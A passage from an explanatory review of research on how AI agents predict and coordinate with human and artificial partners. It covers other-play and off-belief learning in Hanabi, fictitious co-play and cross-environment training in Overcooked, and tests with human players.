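But people turn left with probability 0.5 on their way to the lift and 0.6 on their way to the exit, perhaps because they like to walk past the windows. The correct probability that the person is going to the lift is therefore 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.6), or 0.45, so the exit is slightly more likely. If the next junction is similar, the robot will forecast another left turn with probability 0.77, when the true figure is 0.55. After a second left turn, the robot's confidence in the lift would rise to 0.95, while the correct probability would fall to 0.41.

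More practice at the junction wouldn't help, because the robot would only learn its own probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 more exactly. Inverse planning wouldn't fully solve the problem either. If left is the shorter way to the lift and right the shorter way to the exit, a planner that makes more mistakes turns left less often for the lift and more often for the exit, but neither probability passes 0.5. The robot can therefore become less confident that a left turn means the lift, but it can't conclude that the turn means the exit unless somebody tells it about the windows.

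The robot can correct its error by observing people. Suppose it starts with ten imaginary observations for each goal, drawn from its own policy, and then adds real ones. If the people it sees turn left exactly as often as people do in general, its estimates change as follows:

| People observed with each goal | Estimated chance of left for A | Estimated chance of left for B | Probability of A after a left turn |
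|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.46 |

The first few observations remove much of the error, but removing the rest takes many more. Real samples also vary by chance, so with 100 people per goal, the observed share of left turns will typically be off by about five percentage points, half the difference between 0.5 and 0.6.

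The robot also needs the right kind of observations. A counter at the junction would record that 55 per cent of people turn left. This would seem to confirm the robot's own policy, which implies the same figure because the average of 0.9 and 0.2 is 0.55. To discover the mistake, the robot has to know where people ended up, or at least follow the same person through several junctions. Counting separately for each destination at each junction would require 10,000 observations for twenty junctions, five destinations and 100 people per combination. A network that generalises from one junction to another should need fewer, if people's habits are similar at both.

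Starting from oneself and correcting with evidence is a sensible compromise, and some recent work recommends it. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) states the principle that a machine should use its own thinking process to simulate others when it has no evidence about them. The artificial agents in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) combine self-knowledge and evidence differently. Each agent's model of the other player has the same form as its model of itself, but a separate module predicts the other player's actions from their past interactions.

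### Inferring strategies and intentions

Many newer methods identify a partner's strategy from a set the agent has already practised with. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a signalling game. Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four letters, and Bob has to guess the number, which he learns after each round. There are 24 ways to match four numbers with four letters, so Bob's own code is a poor guide to a new partner's. But once he has seen the letters for three different numbers, he knows his partner's whole code.

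A single policy that trains with many Alices could learn to do this, but Ni and colleagues found that it tended to settle on a fixed way of playing as the number of training partners grew. Their alternative first groups the training partners by how well they work together:

similarity of A and B = cross-play score of A and B / average of A's score with its copy and B's score with its copy

Two agents that both keep left in a corridor have a similarity of 1, while one that keeps left and one that keeps right have a similarity of 0. The method trains a specialist policy for each group of similar partners. When the agent meets a new partner, a network infers the partner's intentions, such as fetching an onion, and the agent uses the specialist for the group the partner most resembles. This did better than a single policy in the signalling game with many training partners, and in Overcooked,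 a video game about two cooks making and serving soup. All the partners were artificial. A person with a habit that none of the groups shared would presumably be matched to the closest group, even if it fit poorly.

Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, study coordination with partners who are often out of sight. Their agent sees only the part of the kitchen around it, and estimates where its partner has gone and what the partner is likely to do. It learns to make these estimates from artificial partners, whose true positions and actions are available during training. With 12 unfamiliar artificial partners in an open kitchen, adding both estimates raised the average reward from 181.6 to 249.0. When the researchers blocked the estimates from reaching the part of the agent that chooses actions, rewards fell, most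 of all with the partners who spent the most time out of view. But in a kitchen that forced the partners to depend on each other, the complete method was hardly better than the best alternative.

Yang and colleagues also had 66 people play with their agent and with two earlier ones. People scored highest with the new agent and most often ranked it first. Something it learned from artificial partners evidently carried over to people, though it may not have been the forecasts. The agents also differed in other ways, and the experiment that isolated the effect of the forecasts used only artificial partners.

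*Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reports a more direct comparison with human partners in Overcooked. An agent that based its actions on a forecast of the person's behaviour had the highest average reward in all five kitchens. A version that made no forecasts generally did worst, and one that made forecasts without explicitly basing its choices on them came in between. Not every difference was statistically significant. A forecast can help when a soup is ready, because an agent that expects the person to deliver it can start preparing the next one.

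How much a prediction helps may also depend on the predictor's role in the task. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (2026) describes experiments in which language models played both a "human" and a "robot" and had to predict each other. In 13 of 16 comparisons, prediction helped the human's rate of successful actions less, or hurt it more, than the robot's. Some of the human's actions were possible only under stricter conditions, so a wrong prediction could make more of them fail.

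Few of these studies measure how accurately a machine predicts people's actions. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does. A language model is given a short stretch of behaviour and writes many small programs that might explain it, such as "wait for the green light, then go". Bayes' rule gives more weight to programs that fit the observed actions, and the weighted programs predict the next action. The method doesn't use the machine's own policy or assume that people plan rationally. In a grid world where people moved coloured blocks, it predicted their actions about as accurately as other people did.

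The program-writing method also needed far less data about the task than behaviour cloning, which trains a model to copy recorded actions. For a version of the grid world with ten scripted characters, the cloning model trained on 900 recorded runs, while the program-writing method worked from the run it was predicting. The language model had already learned from a great deal of human writing, so the method still relies on human data. The people moving the blocks were also working alone, so their next move didn't depend on what they expected a partner to do, whereas in a corridor it would have.

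## Self-play, other-play and arbitrary conventions

Self-play gives an agent as much role experience as it can get, yet the corridor agents still blocked half the strangers they met. This is because self-play rewards agents only for coordinating with the partners they train with.

### The self-play and other-play objectives

Let *J*(π¹, π²) be the average score when one player follows policy π¹ and the other follows π². Self-play searches for the pair of policies with the highest score:

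π* = argmax<sub>π</sub> *J*(π¹, π²)

Both policies in the pair come from the same training run. The formula includes no other policies, so a convention scores well as long as the two copies share it.

Hu and colleagues explain the problem in terms of symmetries. A symmetry φ is a relabelling of a game's situations, observations and actions that leaves its rules and rewards unchanged. Swapping left and right is a symmetry of the corridor. If both players relabel in the same way, their score stays the same:

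*J*(φ(π¹), φ(π²)) = *J*(π¹, π²)

If two left-keepers score 1, two right-keepers must also score 1, and self-play has no reason to prefer either pair. The score can fall only if one player relabels and the other doesn't, which never happens when copies train together. Other-play makes it happen all the time:

π* = argmax<sub>π</sub> E<sub>φ∼Φ</sub> *J*(π¹, φ(π²))

Φ is the set of the game's symmetries, and E is the average over them, with each equally likely. In practice, the program gives each copy its own random relabelling of the world at the start of every training game, so one copy's left may be the other's right. Always keeping left or always keeping right then succeeds in only half the games.

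### Ten levers

Hu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers without seeing the other's choice. If they pull the same lever, they score 1. Nothing distinguishes the levers, so the players can do no better than choose at random, which gives them a one in ten chance of matching.

If one of the levers pays only 0.9, a self-play agent will learn to avoid it, because its copies can earn a full point by settling on any of the other nine. But agents from separate runs will usually settle on different levers. They match one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points.

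Under other-play, the symmetries are all the ways of rearranging the nine levers that pay 1. If an agent always pulls the fourth lever, its relabelled partner is equally likely to pull any of the nine, so the agent again averages 1/9. No rearrangement moves the odd lever, so an agent that pulls it always matches its partner and scores 0.9. An agent that pulls the odd lever with probability *q*, and otherwise one of the nine, averages 0.9*q*² + (1 − *q*)²/9, which is highest when *q* is 1. Other-play agents learned to pull the odd lever, and scored 0.9 with both strangers and their own copies.

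The odd lever would be the best choice even if it paid only 0.2, because it is the only one both players can pick out. Other-play therefore depends on the game having an option that differs from the others. It can't solve the corridor if each walker chooses only once, because keeping left, keeping right and choosing at random all average one half with a relabelled partner. If the walkers can try again, other-play should be able to learn a strategy such as switching sides at random after they block each other.

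Hu and colleagues prove that if one player uses other-play, the partner can't do better with any other learning rule. The proof assumes that the levers have no labels, but real levers do, and people would use them, perhaps by both pulling the lever nearest the door. Hayler and colleagues built a version of the game in which one lever pays 1.01, slightly more than the others, and another has a big red arrow on it. They asked language models to write programs to play it. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the lever that paid more, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the one with the arrow in all six of its runs.

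### A card game with too few hints

Much of the research on this problem uses Hanabi, a cooperative card game. The deck has five colours, each with cards ranked 1 to 5, and the players try to build a pile in each colour in ascending order. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards facing outwards, so they see their partner's cards but not their own. On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or use one of eight shared tokens to give a hint. A hint names a colour or a rank and points out all the partner's cards that match. Discarding a card or completing a pile recovers a token. The players lose a life when one of them plays a card that doesn't fit on its pile, and the third such mistake ends the game, usually with a score of zero. Otherwise the score is the number of cards on the piles, up to 25.

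Hints are too scarce to describe every card fully, so good players use conventions to make each hint convey more information. For example, they might agree to name a card's colour only if the card is playable now, so that the hint "green" also means "play this".

Hanabi's symmetries come from its five interchangeable colours, which can be relabelled in 120 ways (*Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination*, 2022). Ranks aren't interchangeable, because a 1 has to be played before a 2. Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with each of four methods and paired every agent with the others trained by the same method. Two of the methods also trained the agent to predict whether each of its own cards was playable, discardable or unknown.

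| Training method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play with card prediction | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are almost identical, so they can't be used to tell which agents can play with strangers. Ordinary self-play agents lost nearly all their points when they changed partners. In one bad pairing, an agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second".

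Other-play raised the cross-play score by 12.8 points and barely lowered the self-play score. The card-prediction task, which doesn't use symmetries, raised the cross-play score by 15.1, so interchangeable colours were evidently only part of the problem. Hu and colleagues suggest that the task encourages agents to act on the information they have about their cards. Some arbitrary conventions survive other-play because it doesn't penalise rules that stay the same when the colours are relabelled. For example, one agent used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card".

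Pairing agents built from one research group's code may also overstate how well independently designed agents would work together. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested this by varying details of an other-play program for Yokai, another cooperative game. Among the eleven versions that learned to play competently, agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from a different one. This is reassuring, but a single team wrote all the versions, and programs from separate companies would probably differ in more ways.

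### When nobody can list the symmetries

Other-play requires the designer to supply the symmetries. This is easy for coloured cards, but nobody could list every interchangeable feature of a kitchen or a road. *Expected Return Symmetries* proposes learning the symmetries by searching for relabellings that turn one successful self-play policy into another that is equally successful when paired with copies of itself. The search can also find relabellings that swap options that aren't strictly interchangeable, such as two that give the same total reward but at different times. The paper reports that agents trained with the learned relabellings coordinate better with partners they haven't trained with than agents trained with the game's exact symmetries do.

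The method in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) does not use symmetries. It gives agents a bonus for keeping their choices random during training, and afterwards has them always take the action they rate most probable. A large enough bonus stops an accidental preference for the left from becoming a fixed habit, so the agents learn only what works with a partner who might choose left or right.

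In two-player Hanabi, agents trained with a small bonus scored 24.51 with their own copies but 15.45 in cross-play, where they were paired with agents they hadn't trained with. When Forkel and colleagues made the bonus five times larger, the scores were 24.48 and 24.45 respectively. The method didn't work in Yokai, where the gap closed only when the bonus was so large that the agents hardly learned to play.

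### Taking hints literally

Another approach is to control what an agent infers from its partner's behaviour. In off-belief learning, which Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Off-Belief Learning*, the agent assumes that a fixed, simple policy π₀ chose all the past actions, but that everyone will follow the policy it is now learning, π₁, from here on. If *h* is everything the agent has observed and done so far, the value of its position is

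*V*<sup>π₀→π₁</sup>(*h*) = E<sub>*s*∼*B*(*h*)</sub> [*V*<sup>π₁</sup>(*s*)]

Here *s* is a possible full history of the game, including the hidden cards. *B*(*h*) gives the probability of each such history if π₀ had chosen the moves.

At the first level, π₀ acts at random. Suppose a partner says that one of the agent's cards is green, the green pile has reached 2, and the agent can see no other green cards. Two of the eight remaining green cards are 3s, so the card is playable with probability 2/8. A player who shares the convention about playable cards would play it at once. An off-belief agent at this level wouldn't, because a random partner would be just as likely to give the hint whether or not the card was playable. The agent learns that the card is green but infers nothing from its partner's choice to reveal it.

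Hu and colleagues demonstrate the method with a small game that has two very different task positions. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. Alice can switch a light on or leave it off without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the animal, or end the game for 1 point. Bob scores 10 for a correct guess, −10 for a wrong one, and 0.5 for declining to guess.

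Self-play agents used the light as a signal, but some learned that "on" meant cat and others that it meant dog. Pairs from separate runs therefore scored 10 about half the time and −10 the rest, even though every agent had practised as both Alice and Bob. An off-belief agent playing Bob learns nothing from the light, so Alice does best to remove the barrier, and off-belief agents score 10 − 5 = 5 with any partner trained in the same way.

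The agent assumes random behaviour only in the past. If it also expected Bob to act at random from now on, it would value removing the barrier at (10 − 10 + 0.5)/3 − 5, or about −4.8, and would end the game for 1 point instead.

Hayler and colleagues gave a similar game to language models in 2026. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used the light to mean cat, while GPT-5.2 interpreted it as dog, and each described its own choice as the natural one. When the researchers added a written instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions, the models consistently removed the barrier. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, did so even without the instruction. More capable models aren't necessarily better at this, since the newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed the barrier far less often than GPT-5.2.

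In theory, off-belief learning has only one solution for a given π₀ and a fixed amount of randomness in the agent's choices, so independent runs should arrive at the same policy. In Hanabi, first-level agents averaged 20.92 with copies of themselves and 20.85 with agents from other training runs. A team can therefore earn nearly 21 of the 25 points without conventions. The procedure can be repeated with the first-level policy as the new π₀. A second-level agent assumes that its partner was giving useful information, and starts to draw conclusions from which hints the partner chose to give. By the fourth level, the cross-play score was 23.76.

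Off-belief learning avoids arbitrary conventions only in games where players take turns. When both players choose once and at the same time, there are no past actions to reinterpret, and the method is identical to self-play. It would therefore not help the corridor walkers. A designer could have the agents treat simultaneous choices as if one player had moved first, but the agents would then have to agree on which player that was.

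### Conventions that people bring

None of these methods gives an agent any information about people. Hu and colleagues tested their 2020 agents with 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but weren't experts. Each person played one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. Players kept the points they had scored even if they ran out of lives. On the same decks, the other-play agent scored higher 15 times, lower three times and the same twice.

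Removing arbitrary conventions evidently helped with people too. But the other-play agent did much worse with people than with other agents trained in the same way, perhaps partly because the people weren't very strong players. In the 2021 experiments, other-play agents averaged 21.77 in cross-play but 8.55 with a clone trained to copy human players' moves from an online games site. Fourth-level off-belief agents averaged 23.76 in cross-play and 16.76 with the clone. Other-play agents had mostly settled on using rank hints to mean "play this card". When Hu and colleagues paired them with an agent that used colour hints for the same purpose, they averaged 4.05. No relabelling of colours turns one of these conventions into the other, so other-play had not prepared them for it.

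Researchers can measure how much players rely on conventions by comparing how often their plays fail with the failure rate expected from the literal content of the hints. In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) calculated the exact probability that each played card would fail, given only the hints and the visible cards. In games between people on the website hanab.live, the expected failure rate was 31.4 per cent and the actual rate was 5.3 per cent, a gap of 26 percentage points. The gap for off-belief agents rose from 1.6 points at the first level to 21.7 at the fifth.

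A gap shows that the choice of hint carried information beyond its literal content. It doesn't prove that players share a convention, since partners who tend to point out playable cards also produce a gap. People also seem to look for such information when it isn't there. In an older set of games, each person played with agents drawn at random from three types. The cards people played failed 14.4 per cent of the time with an agent that chose its hints to bring about a particular action, and 34.4 per cent of the time with one that gave informative hints without that aim, although the risk was about the same if the hints were taken literally.

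Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, examined which conventions people and off-belief agents share. The most frequent is to play a card immediately after a colour hint. The gap for these plays was 40.3 points for fifth-level agents and 40.9 for people. The agents arrived at this convention without human data, by reasoning from what a helpful partner would say. So it isn't arbitrary in the way that choosing which side of a corridor to walk on is.

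Other habits are harder to work out. In a convention called the finesse, a player hints at one card to get their partner to play another, which the partner identifies by its position in the hand. Fukushima and Puphal found 193 cases in which a person played a card that had received no hints, just after a colour hint about another card. If the hints had carried only their literal meaning, 69.6 per cent of these plays should have failed, but only 5.7 per cent did. Fifth-level agents almost never made such plays, even though they averaged 24.16 points against 18.52 in the human games. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that a method which starts from literal hints may be unable to express such a convention.

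The people in these games belonged to a community that publishes and teaches its conventions, so they could learn the finesse without having to discover it by playing both roles. Casual players may not use it. An agent trained only with copies of itself would have the same trouble as a newcomer who had never read the community's guide.

### Scores with human proxies

*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) sets up a common test of how well agents play with people from this community. Games with people are slow and expensive, so the test uses human proxies, which are models built from human data. Dizdarević and colleagues first trained a clone on 101,096 two-player games from hanab.live. The clone often lost all its lives in situations that the recorded games didn't cover, so two versions of it scored zero in 11 and 18 per cent of games with their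 own copies. The researchers then improved the clone through self-play, with a penalty for departing from its original choices. The resulting proxies almost never scored zero, and their most probable move matched the human move 63 per cent of the time.

Other researchers may train on only 1,858 of the two-player games. They can then enter their agents in 1,000 games with the proxies, and can also test how well the agents predict human moves. The prediction loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the agent gave to the move the person actually made. Lower is better, and being confidently wrong is very costly. These were the main results when the challenge opened:

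| Method | Human games used | Average score with proxies | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to a clone, all data | about 101,000 | 22.59 | 5.00 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | none | 21.04 | 1.33 |
| Best response to a clone | 1,858 | 19.41 | 10.82 |
| Training with a population of agents | none | 14.01 | 3.52 |
| Other-play | none | 13.91 | 7.81 |
| Clone improved by self-play | 1,858 | 12.76 | 0.96 |
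| Self-play | none | 10.16 | 12.60 |
| Clone | 1,858 | 2.12 | 0.86 |

Off-belief learning used no human data and beat every method limited to the released games. Dizdarević and colleagues conclude that existing methods don't make good use of small amounts of human data. Large amounts do help. The best response to a clone trained on all the games scored 1.55 points more than off-belief learning. But this comparison favors human data, because the proxies used as test partners came from the same collection of games, so the agent had in effect trained with a partner very similar to them.

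Other-play averaged 13.91 but had a median of 19, so it played well in most games and failed completely in many others. This is what we would expect if its conventions usually fit the proxies' well enough but sometimes led to a string of misplayed cards.

The table also shows that predicting people and playing well with them are different skills. The clone trained on 1,858 games was the best of the restricted methods at predicting human moves and by far the worst partner. It had learned what people usually do, but not how to recover when a game reached an unfamiliar situation. The best response to that clone scored 19.41 but predicted human moves very badly, partly because an agent trained to pick the best move tends to put nearly all its probability on one option.

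The language model DeepSeek-R1, with no special training in Hanabi, averaged 5.43 points over 100 two-player games. Its average rose to 9.91 when its instructions described the community's conventions. That is still a poor score, and more recent models may do much better, but the improvement came from reading about human habits, without practice in either player's role.

All these scores are for proxies. Dizdarević and colleagues say the real check would be to have people play with the proxies and compare the experience with playing with other people. Any habit the proxies failed to learn also goes untested.

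Apart from the clones and the language model, all the agents in these experiments had practised in both seats. Even so, in Hu and colleagues' 2020 experiment, their average scores with strangers ranged from 2.52 to 22.07, depending on the training method. Experience of every task position is therefore not enough for coordination. Hanabi is less informative about whether such experience helps, because its two seats offer the same actions and differ mainly in which cards the player can see. A cook who has never carried a plate may lack the knowledge of a partner's role that every Hanabi player has. But if the plate-fetcher's habits resemble the finesse more than the colour hint, the cook will have to learn them from her, from someone who has watched her, or from a written account.

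## Training with varied partners and environments

Designers could have an agent learn human habits from people, or they could vary its training so much that a person is one more unfamiliar partner. Researchers have compared these approaches mainly in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. In one of its kitchens, the two partners have completely different jobs, which doesn't happen in Hanabi.

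### Self-play agents and a cloned partner

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, created the research version of the game. At each time step, a cook can move one square, stand still or interact with whatever is in front of them. To earn 20 points, the team has to put three onions in a pot, let them cook for 20 steps, put the soup on a plate and take it to the serving counter.

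There are five standard kitchens. In Coordination Ring, a path runs around a central counter, and the cooks block each other unless they go around in the same direction. In Forced Coordination, a counter separates the cooks. One can reach only the onions and plates, and has to pass them across to the other, who can reach only the pots and the serving counter.

Self-play had produced agents that beat experts at competitive games such as Go, but Carroll and colleagues suspected that this success wouldn't carry over to cooperation. An agent gains when an opponent plays worse than expected, but when a partner does, both lose. In one of their examples, an agent chooses an option that could earn 8 points, but the partner responds badly and the team gets 1 point, the worst possible result.

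The comparison of self-play with learning from people used about 16 recorded games between people in each kitchen. Half of the games were used to train a behaviour clone, which then became the training partner for an agent. The other half were used to train a second clone, which served as a human proxy in tests. The self-play agents scored far lower with this proxy than with copies of themselves. The agent trained with the first clone did considerably better with the proxy than the self-play agents did.

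Sixty people then played in all five kitchens, each with one type of agent. The clone-trained agent scored higher than the agents trained without human data in three kitchens, and about as well as the best of them in the other two. Its overall advantage over ordinary self-play was statistically significant (p = 0.01). But Carroll and colleagues had removed 41 games, including many in which people seemed to be obstructing the agent to see what it would do. With those games included, the advantage was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

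They also tested how well each policy predicted what these people did, which bears more directly on role experience. The self-play agents predicted poorly and the clones fairly well. A self-play agent controls both cooks during training, so it had practised in every task position. The clones had learned from records of both positions but had never practised in either. So in this game, practice in the partner's position wasn't enough to predict people, and an AI with human data could predict them fairly well without it. As in Hanabi, the size of the gap is partly due to the measure's heavy penalty for confident mistakes.

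The clone behaved more erratically than a copy of the agent would have, so it exposed the agent to more situations. That variety might have made the clone a useful training partner even if it had not behaved like a person. Carroll and colleagues thought this explanation unlikely, but they acknowledged that sufficiently varied training might recover most of the lost performance, and suggested training a single agent in many different kitchens.

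### Fictitious co-play

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), Strouse, McKee and colleagues varied the partners instead, using a method called fictitious co-play. They first trained 32 self-play agents separately, from different random starting points, so that the agents could settle on different conventions. They kept three versions of each agent: one from before training, one that earned about half of the final score, and the finished one. They then trained a new agent with partners drawn at random from these 96 versions. The partners no longer learned, so the new agent had to adapt to them.

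Including the unfinished versions greatly improved the results. With a human proxy, agents trained with all three versions helped deliver an average of 10.6 soups per game, compared with 4.7 for agents trained only with finished partners. With untrained partners, the averages were 8.6 and 1.0. The number of separately trained partners mattered less. Four were enough for 8.4 deliveries with the proxy, and increasing the number from 32 to 128 hardly helped.

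This makes sense because people spent much of each game standing still, which a fully trained self-play agent rarely does. An agent trained only with competent partners may never have had to deal with one who stops in a doorway.

In a test with 114 people, teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with a self-play or clone-trained agent. People also preferred it as a partner, although the preference over the clone-trained agent was only just significant (p = 0.047). Where there were two pots, it used them about equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one.

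Training with varied artificial partners therefore worked better than training with human data in this experiment, but there was little human data. Strouse and colleagues recorded five games per kitchen and trained the clone on half of them, whereas Carroll and colleagues' clone had learned from about eight games of the same length.

Fictitious co-play also leaves experience of the task roles largely intact, although it replaces experience of people with experience of other agents. Each of the 32 original agents controlled both cooks, so in Forced Coordination it learned both to pass ingredients and to make soup. The published pseudocode for the second stage pairs the new agent with a partner without fixing which cook the new agent controls. In the other four kitchens, either cook can do every job.

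Random starting points and unfinished training produce only some of the variety found among people. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who dislikes onions and tries to make tomato soup. A fictitious co-play agent ignores this preference and adds onions to the pot, which makes the soup worthless. Its training partners had all learned to maximise the same score, so none of them preferred tomatoes.

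Partners can also divide the work in ways that training didn't cover. *PopGen* (2026) tests agents with partners that do only half the work. A self-play agent never put an onion in the pot, whichever partner it had, and did almost nothing when its partner was already plating and serving. Fictitious co-play agents also concentrated on plating. An agent trained with more deliberately varied partners switched jobs and put about five onions in the pot per game. So a self-play agent can control both cooks in training and still fail to take over a job its partner leaves undone.

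### Varying the kitchen

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, took up the suggestion of training in many kitchens. They kept ordinary self-play but varied the environment. Their simplest example is a game in which two agents start on opposite sides of a grid and must step onto different green squares. Self-play agents might learn that the red agent goes up and the blue agent goes down, an arbitrary convention like keeping left in the corridor. Fictitious co-play agents can learn to take whichever square the partner leaves free, but they fail if the squares move.

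Cross-environment cooperation puts the agents and the green squares in new places at the start of every training game. A convention like "red goes up" is then useless, because up may lead nowhere. This has some of the effect of other-play, but the designer doesn't have to list the game's symmetries. Jha and colleagues left the original grid out of training and then tested the agents on it. With partners from other training runs, the agents earned 93.1 per cent of the maximum, compared with 95.5 per cent for ideal play.

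For Overcooked, Jha and colleagues wrote a program that can generate more than 10<sup>17</sup> kitchens by moving the onions, plates, pots and serving counters. In kitchens with a dividing counter, it also randomises which cook starts on which side. They again left the five standard kitchens out of training, but in cross-play in those kitchens, their agents outscored fictitious co-play agents that had trained there. In 100 other new kitchens, the fictitious co-play agents scored zero. They had apparently learned sequences of actions, such as walking to the third square and interacting, that don't work when the pot is somewhere else.

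Eighty people then played with the agents in two of the standard kitchens. They scored higher with the cross-environment agent than with the fictitious co-play agent, but lower than with E3T, a self-play method that makes the training partner partly random and learns to predict its actions. The E3T agent had an advantage because it had trained in the test kitchens. People still rated the cross-environment agent better at adapting to them, and they collided with it least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that the cross-environment agent may have scored lower because it adapted to people who were playing badly.

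Carroll and colleagues were therefore at least partly right that an agent trained in enough kitchens might cope with people. Jha and colleagues also tried adding partner variety with E3T in the generated kitchens, but the combination scored 28 points in cross-play in the standard kitchens, compared with 131 for their original method. The random partners seem to have made an already difficult training problem too noisy.

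### How much coordination Overcooked requires

An agent may fail with a stranger because the two follow different conventions, or because the stranger leads it into a situation it has never seen. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) uses a variant of the cat-and-dog game to show that the second problem can occur without the first. Alice presses any one of several buttons and a numbered bulb lights up. Whether the number is odd or even always reveals the animal, so Bob can guess correctly without the two agreeing on a button. Self-play agents still failed with new partners, because each Bob had learned about only the bulbs that its own Alice usually lit. A Bob trained with an Alice that pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with all of these partners.

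Gessler and colleagues suspected that most failures in Overcooked were of this kind. They let separately trained agents play together, saved the situations that arose, and started later training games from those situations. The agents still trained only with their own copies, so they had no opportunity to agree on a convention. The average scores were:

| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play, with own copy | Ordinary self-play, with other agents | Varied starts, with own copy | Varied starts, with other agents |
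|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In the other two kitchens, ordinary self-play agents did almost as well with partners they hadn't trained with as with copies of themselves. Gessler and colleagues conclude that the old game mostly tests whether agents can handle unfamiliar situations, which would explain why such different kinds of variety all help.

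Their new version limits what each cook can see. In some kitchens, only one cook knows which recipe the team needs and has to convey it to the other. Varied starts are much less useful here. In one such kitchen, agents trained with varied starts averaged 156 points with their own copies and −17 with other agents. Scores can be negative because a team loses points for delivering the wrong soup. Other-play agents averaged 122 with their own copies and 4 with other agents, and fictitious co-play agents averaged 64 and 46. The fictitious co-play agents had trained with a fairly small group of partners and might have improved with more, but no method came close to solving the problem.

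A high score with people in the original Overcooked is weak evidence that an agent can predict them, because both cooks can see the whole kitchen and an agent can do well by responding sensibly to what it currently sees. Measuring how accurately the agent predicts its partner is more informative.

### Varying partners and kitchens together

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, measured such forecasts with an agent that had trained with varied partners in varied kitchens. Their method, cross-environment co-play, again has two stages. In the first, they train eight agents separately by self-play, each across a huge range of generated kitchens. They keep early, middle and late versions of six of these as training partners, and set the other two aside for testing. In the second stage, a new agent trains with these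 partners, who no longer learn, and the kitchens continue to vary. It learns a policy π that maximises

*J*(π) = E<sub>*m*∼*M*, *p*∼*P*</sub> [*S*(π, *p*, *m*)]

Here *S* is the team's score when the agent plays with partner *p* in kitchen *m*, and E is the average over the kitchens *M* and the partners *P*. Fictitious co-play uses the same formula with a single fixed kitchen. Cross-environment cooperation varies the kitchen but always pairs the agent with a copy of π.

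The agent also learns to predict what the game will look like one step later. A recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier steps, summarises everything the agent has seen so far as a list of numbers, *z*<sub>*t*</sub>. A second part of the network uses that summary and the agent's own action, *a*<sub>*t*</sub>, to predict the next state, *s*<sub>*t*+1</sub>. The prediction loss is

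*L* = E [−log P(*s*<sub>*t*+1</sub> | *z*<sub>*t*</sub>, *a*<sub>*t*</sub>)]

The loss for a step would be 0.36 (using natural logarithms) if the network gave the actual next state a probability of 0.7, and 2.30 if the probability were only 0.1. Training maximises *J* − *λL*, where *λ* sets the weight of the prediction loss. The agent already knows its own action, and the rules of the kitchen don't change, so it mainly has to learn what the partner will do. When Zhang and colleagues removed the prediction loss, cross-play scores fell clearly.

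A simpler game, where both agents had to go to the same one of two goals, tested whether partner variety was needed as well. Agents trained by cross-environment self-play coped with new goal locations but did worse with new partners. When both the locations and the partners were new, these agents scored about half as much as those trained by the combined method. Varying the environment evidently doesn't eliminate every convention.

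In the human test, 73 people each played in one of two standard kitchens, Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit, with six kinds of agent for 200 steps each. Teams with the new agent scored significantly more than teams with any of the others, although the new agent had never trained in either kitchen and four of the other five had. People also rated it as more adaptive and less frustrating.

Zhang and colleagues derived the agent's forecast of its partner's next move by comparing the partner's current position with its position in the predicted next state. The partner could move up, down, left or right, or stay put. The forecasts were more accurate than chance for both artificial partners and people, although the agent had never encountered people in training.

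They also looked at what information the network's summary, *z*<sub>*t*</sub>, contained about the partner. A simple classifier could use it to tell whether an artificial partner was an early, middle or late version, and became more accurate as the game went on. The same analysis didn't work on an agent trained by cross-environment self-play. When they applied the classifier to games with people, the people it labelled "late" reported the most experience with Overcooked on average, though the relationship was loose.

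The agent also acted differently with different artificial partners. In one situation, it was holding an onion, the nearest pot contained one onion and another pot contained two. The agent tended to put its onion in the nearest pot if its partner was well trained, because the partner would probably bring the third. With a poorly trained partner, it tended to walk to the other pot and complete that soup itself.

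### What the forecasts show

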